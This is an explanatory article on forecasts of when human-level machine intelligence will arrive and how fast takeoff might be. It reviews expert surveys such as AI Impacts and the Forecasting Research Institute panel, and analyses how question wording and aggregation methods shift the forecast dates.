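# Forecasting when human-level machine intelligence will arrive and how fast it will develop

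## What is being forecast, and by what methods?

Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence estimate when machines will be able to do the work that people do, and how quickly their abilities will grow around that point. They come from surveys of AI researchers, comparisons with earlier technologies, and quantitative models of how AI develops.

A *timeline* is a forecast of when machines will reach a stated level of capability. *Takeoff* is the period of progress between two stated levels, and a takeoff forecast estimates its length. An early timeline need not come with a fast takeoff. One person may expect human-level machines in 2060 and machines far more capable than people within the following year, while another expects human-level machines in 2030 and then decades of slow progress. The timeline affects how long people have to prepare, and the length of takeoff affects how long they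 would have to react once the change was under way.

### The milestones

Both kinds of forecast need a defined level of capability, and forecasters have not settled on one. The largest surveys of AI researchers use *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Taken literally, "every task" covers physical work as well as thinking. "More cheaply" excludes a machine that can do a job but costs more than the person it would replace. The plural "machines" allows a collection of specialised systems to qualify. Grace and colleagues also told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

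An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), used the same name for a less demanding standard, machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Its dates are therefore not directly comparable with those from later surveys.

Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents about the *full automation of labour* (FAOL), which arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecasts for FAOL are decades later than those for HLMI, even though the two definitions nearly coincide, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. For the newest round of the survey, whose answers date from December 2024, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives an even chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL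 by 2098.

Both survey questions include the instruction to think about feasibility, so the wording does not support reading FAOL as an economy that has actually replaced its workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the field from the research organisation RAND, describes it that way. Some respondents may also have read FAOL as adoption, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

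Machines could become able to do every task some time before every job is automated. If a laboratory finished a system tomorrow that could do any accountant's work for a tenth of the salary, accounting would be automatable at once, but firms would still employ accountants while they rewrote contracts, satisfied regulators and found enough computing capacity to run the system. Sarma and colleagues cite studies showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades, although they expect software to spread faster than factory wiring did. They point out that a researcher who forecasts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

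*Transformative AI* is defined by its effect on the world, which must be at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Sarma and colleagues trace this usage to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI could arrive before HLMI if machines that still failed at many tasks sped up science or growth enough, or long after HLMI if adoption were slow.

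*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is the loosest of the terms. It usually means AI that can do almost all intellectual work at human level, which leaves out manual work, but OpenAI's charter sets the bar at most economically valuable work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the term only as a vague label and forecasts narrower milestones instead. One of these is the *automated coder*, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. An AI meets this standard if the project, with no human coders and 5% of its computing supply given to the AI, would move as fast as it would with human coders who had no AI to help them. Such a system could exist while machines were still poor at plumbing, or at deciding which experiments are worth running. Forecasters care about it because it could speed up the research that leads to the other milestones.

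### Two measures of takeoff

A forecast of takeoff speed must define when takeoff starts and ends. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the task and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The AI must be able to perform the task, and there must be enough computing capacity to run copies of it in place of everyone who now does that task. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. At 5%, a single success such as driverless vehicles might be enough to reach the threshold, and at 50%, AI might already be transforming the economy.

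The other common measure is the time from human level to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far above human level. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked how likely it is that machines will be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty years. The AI Futures Project measures from an earlier point, the automated coder, to the point when AI exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between those humans and the median professional.

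Davidson's stretch therefore ends roughly where the second measure begins, and "a takeoff of three years" means little until someone names the end points. Even specialists mix them up. Sarma and colleagues at one point describe Davidson's model as timing the step from human-level to superhuman AI, which he discusses but did not make his focus. (Language models drafted most of their guide, and the human authors then checked it.)

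Forecasters disagree about whether early arrival goes with fast takeoff. In Davidson's model it does, because if AGI is easy to build, the gap between partial and full automation is smaller and developers close it faster. The AI Futures model also tends to link the two, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped make it, is not sure this link is correct. He argues that if AGI comes late, vast amounts of computing hardware will have accumulated by then, so the first method that works could improve extremely fast.

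### How to read a probabilistic forecast

Since nobody knows the date, a careful forecast gives a probability for each year, usually the cumulative probability that the milestone will have arrived by then, such as by 2040. This probability is never lower for a later year. The *median* is the year in which it reaches 50%, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the years in which it reaches 10% and 90%.

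Eli Lifland, who also helped make the AI Futures model, gave such a timeline in December 2025. He put a 10% chance on the milestone arriving by mid-2027 (his 10th percentile), 50% by mid-2032 (his median) and 90% by 2085 (his 90th percentile), which leaves a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. The median is only five years after the 10th percentile but more than fifty years before the 90th. This lopsidedness makes sense, because the milestone can't arrive before the present but has no latest possible date. A headline that reported only "2032" would leave out nearly all of this and suggest that Lifland expects the milestone that year, when he thinks it as likely as not to come later.

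Survey medians need more careful interpretation because analysts construct them. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, analysts fit a continuous probability distribution to the few answers each respondent gave, then combine the distributions. Grace and colleagues combined theirs by averaging the cumulative curves. If one respondent gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2040 and another gives 20%, the averaged curve reaches 50% in 2040, so the "expert median" is 2040 even though neither respondent put the chance at 50% for that year.

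Many forecasts are also conditional. In the HLMI question, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL question did not include this assumption. Anyone who thinks a major war or a collapse of research funding is fairly likely should therefore expect HLMI later than the survey's forecast.

A cut-off year is another frequent condition. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and says that if it does, the median date is 2050. Then

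P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given arrival before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The overall chance by 2050 is 40%, so the unconditional median is some time after 2050. Davidson's published distribution of takeoff speeds is also conditional, because it counts only simulated futures in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks by 2100. In his model, takeoff tends to be slower when AGI is harder to build, so leaving out the latest arrivals probably makes takeoff look somewhat faster.

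### Computation as a yardstick

Quantitative models usually project the amount of computation used to train AI systems. This is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. (FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, measures a computer's speed.) The amounts are so large that forecasters count them in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. An increase from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP is two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold.

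Measures of raw computation leave out improvements in algorithms, which get more from the same hardware. *Effective compute* includes them by multiplying computation by the gain in software since some base year. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. If a laboratory trained one system with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2020 and another with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, its computation rose tenfold, but its effective compute rose a hundredfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms. Because the two gains multiply, their orders of magnitude add. In this example, one order of magnitude comes from hardware and spending and the other from software.

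Effective compute rests on the assumption that every algorithmic advance is equivalent to a reduction in the computation needed. Davidson openly accepts this, and in his framework AGI comes from improving and scaling up present methods, without a new paradigm. If human-level AI needs an idea that no amount of 2020-style training could replace, effective compute is the wrong measure of how much progress remains.

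### Three routes to a forecast

*Expert elicitation* asks people who know the subject, or who forecast well, for dates and probabilities. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. Surveys can also ask how fast AI will develop. In August 2025, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), experts and superforecasters (people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Elicitation can draw on knowledge that no one has written into an equation, but, as Grace and colleagues concede, expertise in AI research does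 not make someone an expert in forecasting it.

The *outside view* bases a forecast on how often, or how fast, similar things have happened, setting aside the details of AI. The forecaster chooses a *reference class*, the set of past cases they regard as similar, and calculates a rate or a typical duration from it. If four out of twenty comparably ambitious research goals had been met within 25 years of serious effort, the starting estimate for the next one would be 20%. This method doesn't require a theory of intelligence, which is useful where theories disagree. But the result depends almost entirely on the choice of class, and it is hard to say which events resemble the arrival of machines that can do all human work.

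A *structured model* breaks the question into quantities and links them with equations. Its inputs are measurements, such as the growth of training computation or of the *time horizon* (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate), and guesses for whatever can't be measured. Its output is a date or a duration. The AI Futures Project describes a very simple example, which extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing roughly 4.1-fold annually, until it reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The project gives this some weight but also finds it faintly silly, based on the outside view that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off.

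The core of Davidson's model is the increase in effective compute needed to reach AGI, divided by the rate of increase. His best guess is that AGI needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. If human investment alone adds half an order of magnitude a year, getting from one to the other takes eight years. The full model also calculates how much AI's own contribution to research would shorten that time. Because the inputs are uncertain, some by many orders of magnitude, modellers run the calculation many times, drawing each input's value at random from a distribution. This method, called *Monte Carlo simulation*, produces a distribution of results instead of a single answer.

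In practice, forecasters combine these methods. AI Futures says that only some of its model's parameter values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses, so that part of the forecast is expert elicitation with two or three experts. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave late 2030, but he set his median at mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not found and for possible shortages of training data.

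### Who uses the forecasts

Most of this work comes from small research organisations and their philanthropic funders, with contributions from academics, forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, and AI companies. Sarma and colleagues name its users as officials who set national policy, investors, and laboratory leaders who plan research.

These users do not all need forecasts of the same milestone. A dangerous capability can do harm before its developer has deployed it widely, so safety and security measures have to be timed to when the capability emerges. Labour and education policymakers can wait for measurable economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they believed they had.

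## When do experts expect human-level machine intelligence?

In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists answered a poll on how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. The AI researcher Donald Michie published the results the following year. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, roughly equal numbers chose twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. The poll seems to have offered only about five choices, according to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, so anyone who expected it to take thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty.

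Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups about their less demanding version of HLMI in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they invited replied. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The paper's summary gives the 50% date as "around 2040-2050" because the groups differed. The median date was 2040 for people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence, and 2050 for both the field's most-cited authors and a Greek association of AI researchers. The conference attendees supplied 72 of the 170 replies, which helps explain why the overall median matches theirs.

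The audience seems to have mattered even more in some smaller polls that Müller and Bostrom collected. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name, 41% of 123 voters said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2045 for a 50% chance of machines doing Nobel-quality research. The two polls used different questions, but they also had different kinds of respondents, since people who think general AI is impossible are unlikely to attend a conference on how to build it.

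### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, chooses its respondents more systematically. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues, and it has asked largely the same questions in four rounds since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the latest round.

| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
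|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. The dates for the fourth come from Portfolio, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 round. The respondent counts cover each survey as a whole. AI Impacts asks each person only some of the questions, so in the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question.

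The HLMI date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year and another five years earlier in the year after that. The time from each survey to an even chance of HLMI fell from 45 years to 18, although only eight years had passed. The FAOL date first moved 28 years later, then 66 years earlier. It is still more than half a century after the HLMI date, probably in part because of how the questions are worded.

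The 2023 jump came after the launch of ChatGPT and other prominent advances, but AI Impacts had also expanded its sample from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of respondents who had published at the two original venues held very similar views to the full sample, so the change in recruitment probably explains little of the shift. The early end of the forecast moved much less than the middle. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey.

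Forecasts for narrower achievements also moved less. AI Impacts asks when AI will be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date came forward by an average of one year, though for 11 of them it moved later. Compared with 2016, the expected dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a task expected in six years can't come forward by thirteen. But the task forecasts suggest that respondents had changed their minds more about human-level machine intelligence than about the steps they could picture. Of the four occupations in the survey, only AI researcher had an earlier expected automation date in 2023 than in 2016.

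Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. For example, a researcher who had worked in an area for ten years and thought it had covered a third of the distance would have twenty years to wait. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI, although the projection concerns one area of AI at a time. Most respondents said that progress in their area had sped up during their careers, and accounting for this would shorten the projected wait.

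Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the December 2024 round and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. It warned that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds people to invite.

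### Newer panels and polls

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about AGI more recently, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, with 2025 performance as the standard. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

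The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Allowing for the 20% chance that the panel does not reach agreement this century, the experts' overall estimates are roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the 80% chance of agreement and the dates are medians of separate answers and may not come from the same person.

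The panelists were also forecasting one another's opinions. Someone who was sure that AGI would arrive in 2045, but thought that experts would argue about it for five years, should have answered 2050. The Institute changed the wording of an earlier report after criticism on a similar point. As a reader pointed out in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that presented the panel, the report had treated a forecast of what share of panelists would choose a scenario as the probability of that scenario.

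The panel's AGI is in most respects an easier target than HLMI, since it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than the worker. Yet the panel's date is later than AI Impacts' 2042, even before adjusting for the 20%, and the panelists answered about sixteen months after AI Impacts' respondents. The difference may be partly due to the requirements that the system be on sale and that most of the panel accept it, or to the presence of economists on the panel.

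Even so, the panel's expectations have risen. In mid-2025 and again in this survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Most people changed their answer by no more than one level.

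Forecasters who follow AI closely have tended to give earlier dates. On Metaculus, the median for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. The forecasting group Samotsvety put its median at 2043 in 2023. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for machines better than humans at every cognitive task, among people who had submitted predictions about AI progress in 2025. That target excludes manual work, and people who enter a forecasting exercise about AI may already expect rapid progress.

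Some researchers think that AGI has already arrived. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 people with published or preprint work on AI between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, states that 22.3% of respondents said AGI exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five. About two-thirds therefore think AGI is here or expect it within five years. But 52.4% of respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% gave both answers. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or they may have understood AGI differently in the two questions. This was a small press poll and deserves much less weight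 than the larger surveys.

Laboratory leaders expect faster progress than the median expert on the Institute's panel, according to Portfolio's summary of the panel's findings. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its Astra model, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Company leaders see unreleased systems before others do, but they also have products to sell. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI differently from the Institute, so Brockman and the panel could agree about what Astra can do and still disagree about when AGI arrives.

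### How much individuals disagree

A median does not show how uncertain each person is about the date or how much people disagree with each other. The range from 2039 to 2065 in the Forecasting Research Institute's results describes how uncertain a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree.

Müller and Bostrom's results show the second. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 153 years. The form accepted any year up to 5000, and a few very distant answers pulled the mean up while hardly affecting the median. Seven respondents said that the chance would never reach 50%, and 28, about one in six, said that it would never reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. Counting "never" as a very late date would have made the 90% median later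 than 2075.

Grace and colleagues instead replaced "never" with 100 million years in the 2023 survey, so the people who gave that answer still count towards the combined forecast. They also warn that the band of uncertainty around the average forecast in their graphs is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 only because the larger sample made the average more precise, not because respondents' forecasts had converged.

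Specialists who know each other's arguments can disagree just as much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. Evidence from a single year does little to settle such disputes. Among people who made predictions for 2025, those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

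Unlike survey medians, individual forecasts sometimes come with reasons. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, one commentator defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The early dates come from extending the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, with some allowance for AI speeding up its own development. The later dates allow for a possible shortage of computing power around 2028, or for a weakness in current AI that its more obvious faults now hide. The probability left for dates after 2045 mainly reflects the chance that the commentator is wrong about everything. The commentator also gives a 50% chance that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives.

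### What the surveys say about takeoff

Like AI Impacts, Müller and Bostrom asked about the two years and the thirty years after HLMI. The table gives the median answers. The first two rows are not exactly comparable, because Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, while AI Impacts asked about all professions.

| Change after HLMI | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Grace and colleagues, 2022 and 2023 |
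|---|---|---|---|
| AI far above human level within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI far above human level within 30 years | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| Technological progress dramatically faster within 2 years | not asked | 20% | 20% |
| Technological progress dramatically faster within 30 years | not asked | 80% | 80% |

Neither survey asked directly for the most likely length of takeoff, but it can be roughly estimated by drawing a straight line between the probabilities respondents gave for two years and thirty years after HLMI. The line reaches 50% at about 19 years for Müller and Bostrom's respondents and about 24 years for AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. These estimates could be too high or too low, because the probability may not rise at a constant rate between the two points.

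Between 2016 and 2023, the surveyed researchers as a group came to expect HLMI sooner, but they didn't come to expect a much faster takeoff. The date by which they gave HLMI an even chance of arriving moved 14 years earlier. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would be far above human level within two years of HLMI stayed at 10%, while the estimate for within thirty years rose by ten percentage points. In Davidson's model, by contrast, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together.

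AI Impacts also asked about the argument for an *intelligence explosion*. The argument assumes that AI systems do nearly all research and development. Improvements in AI would then speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and in less than five years this loop could make technology advance more than ten times faster. In both 2022 and 2023 the median respondent thought there was about an even chance (41–60%) that the argument was broadly correct. The median respondent also gave only a 20% chance to dramatically faster progress within two years. These answers can both hold, because an acceleration could take longer than two years and still fit the argument's five-year limit. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not, on the whole, expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

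Individuals disagree about takeoff too. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median chance of superintelligence within thirty years was 90% among attendees of the AGI conferences and 50% among the most-cited authors. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found a similar divide in interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees accepted that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly, but those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The interviews are evidence that the divide exists, but a hand-picked sample of 25 is not enough to estimate how wide it is across the field. AI Impacts' sample probably has too few company researchers, so if the divide is wide, its survey probably understates how fast the profession as a whole expects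 takeoff to be.

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 still considered the argument's starting assumption distant. By November 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models had written more than 90% of the code it merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labour. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of respondents said AI could already help build a better version of itself that could continue the process with little human involvement, and another 21.4% expected this within two years. However, writing code and running experiments are only part of research and development, and people could still be deciding which experiments to run.

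## Why do survey answers differ by decades?

The wording of the question affects AI Impacts' HLMI date much more than the details of the calculation do. In the 2023 survey, asking for a probability instead of a year moved the date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69 years.

### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts gives half of its respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asks how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach each one. It gives the other half three periods and asks for the chance that HLMI arrives within each. Grace and colleagues call these the *fixed-probabilities* and *fixed-years* framings. The periods are 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI but 10, 20 and 50 for most other milestones. The 40 was originally a mistake, but AI Impacts has kept it so that its survey rounds stay comparable.

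AI Impacts fits a continuous curve to each respondent's three points to estimate probabilities for the years in between. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and have a long tail to the right. It chooses the curve's two parameters to minimize the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's. It then averages everyone's probability for each year. The published date is the year in which this averaged curve reaches 50%.

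Take two invented respondents, Ana and Ben, who answer in 2023. Ana gives HLMI a 10% chance within 1.5 years, 50% within 10 years and 90% within 33. Ben's periods for the same probabilities are 9, 60 and 199 years. Both sets of answers lie on the simplest kind of gamma curve, where the chance that HLMI has still not arrived halves at regular intervals, every 10 years for Ana and every 60 for Ben. The averaged probability after *t* years is

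P(t) = ½ × (1 − 2^(−t/10)) + ½ × (1 − 2^(−t/60)).

Ana's median is 2033 and Ben's is 2083, so the average of their medians is 2058. The average of their probability curves reaches 50% sooner, after about 22 years, in 2045, when Ana's probability is 78% and Ben's is 22%. But the averaged curve takes 139 years to reach 90%, longer than the 116-year average of their two answers for 90%, because Ben's lower probabilities hold it down.

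Averaging the years directly, though simpler, doesn't work on the actual survey answers because AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years. According to Adamczewski, the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

### What the 2024 reanalysis found

Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis with different choices at each step, starting with the curves fitted to each respondent's answers. A gamma curve generally cannot pass through three given points, and some of the fits were bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, partly because the fitting rule penalizes a miss of five percentage points near certainty no more than the same miss near 50%. But when he used curves that pass through all three points, the combined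 forecast hardly changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he does not fully understand why the bad ones matter so little.

Replacing the average with the median made more difference. Suppose three respondents give FAOL a 1%, 2% and 60% chance of arriving by 2040. The mean is 21% and the median is 2%. The real answers for 2040 are similar, with most near zero and a few much higher. For distant years the pattern reverses, because most people are nearly certain and a minority of sceptics lower the mean. A forecast built from medians therefore starts rising later, approaches 100% earlier and looks more confident. It reaches 50% in a very similar year to the published forecast, for both HLMI and FAOL.

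Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which responds more strongly to extreme answers than the ordinary mean does. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. But many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can reduce the geometric mean of odds to zero.

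His other large change was to merge the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considered them two wordings of nearly the same question.

| Version of the 2023 forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, averaged curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

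(Grace and colleagues give 2116 for the FAOL median, slightly later than Adamczewski's 2110.)

The merged median is 26 years later than the familiar 2047. Nearly all of that shift must come from the merging, since switching from means to medians barely moves the middle of either forecast. Whether to merge depends on why the two sets of answers differ. If FAOL respondents misread the question, merging mixes their mistake into the result. Adamczewski makes the practical argument that readers will remember one number whatever the researchers do, and that so far they have remembered the earlier one. He looked at 20 works that cited the survey and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. He would prefer reporting two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

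### A year or a probability

The two framings produced different raw answers, before anyone fitted a curve to them. Respondents asked for the number of years until an even chance of HLMI gave a median of 20. Among those asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, the median was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only for 40 years. AI Impacts assigned the framings at random, so the difference comes from the wording rather than from differences between the two groups.

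After fitting and averaging the answers, Grace and colleagues get an even chance within 17 years from the first group and within 34 years from the second, or by roughly 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Narrower questions show the same effect. When AI Impacts asked how likely machines were to be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2073, the median answer was 90%. When it asked when the chance would reach 90%, at least 85% of respondents named a year before 2073.

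Grace and colleagues do not know which framing gives better forecasts. One guess is that the listed periods may suggest to respondents that 40 or 50 years is a reasonable time to consider. The framing effect makes the estimated date less reliable than the trend, because every round has used both framings. In 2023, even the longer of the two estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years from 2022.

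### Tasks or occupations

AI Impacts still considers the cause of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts unclear, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no respondent had to notice that the answers conflict.

Fear of disruption could explain part of the gap, since the FAOL question did not tell respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted, but it is a poor explanation for the whole gap. In Adamczewski's figures, the probability of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while the probability of FAOL is only 20% in 2051. If disruption alone accounted for the difference, the chance of a disruption bad enough to block automation by 2051 would have to be at least 60%, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. Few people would think such a disruption that likely in less than three decades.

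Respondents may also read the definitions in ways AI Impacts did not intend. Besides the confusion with adoption, Grace and colleagues suspect from testing the questions that some people think of physical work when they picture occupations but not tasks. This second explanation fits badly with another result. AI Impacts asked FAOL respondents to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56), then management and the arts. Healthcare involves a lot of physical work, but people thinking mainly of physical work would presumably have named more builders and plumbers. The adoption explanation is harder to dismiss, because patients or employees might well refuse a machine doctor or manager.

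The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before they reach FAOL, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name a job they think will be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it. Anyone who has just given a late date for one job can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. HLMI respondents don't have to think of the hardest task before they answer, and many apparently don't. In 2023 the combined forecast for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem was 27 years, three years longer than the forecast for HLMI, which covers "every task". The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since most human workers can't solve such problems either. The evidence for the order effect remains indirect, because everyone who saw the FAOL definition had answered the occupation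 questions first.

Hasty answers probably make all of this worse. Respondents took a median of about 16 minutes to complete the whole survey, and only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive. AI Impacts removed answers from 196 people who gave lower probabilities for later years, which is impossible in a cumulative forecast. Haste can explain why wording has so much influence, but not why the occupation wording produces later dates.

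Katja Grace accepts much of this criticism. Her defence of the survey's methods, *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions among the survey's main weaknesses. She replies that AI Impacts uses several framings to expose the problem, and tests questions by having people think aloud as they answer. She also argues that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and that informed people's explicit guesses are often better than a policymaker's unstated ones. This is a reasonable argument for running the survey, but it gives little support to any particular arrival year.

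### Who answers

AI Impacts' surveys of researchers had response rates of about 15% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. Grace says such rates are normal. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested that about 10% is typical when more than 20,000 people are invited. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate.

A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. To limit this bias, AI Impacts paid respondents $50, sent repeated reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also showed certain questions to only some respondents, and some critics have wrongly inferred from the small number of answers that many people skipped those questions or gave up. According to Grace, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, on average, and 95% of those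 who started the survey reached the end.

People with a strong interest in advanced AI may still be keener to take part. Grace thinks this is probably true of AI safety researchers but that there are too few of them to matter much. In her main check, people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk of human extinction as everyone else. As a rough limit on the effect on dates, if all of the 7.6% who had thought a great deal about HLMI were certain it would arrive by 2047, removing them would lower the combined probability for that year from 50% to about 46%.

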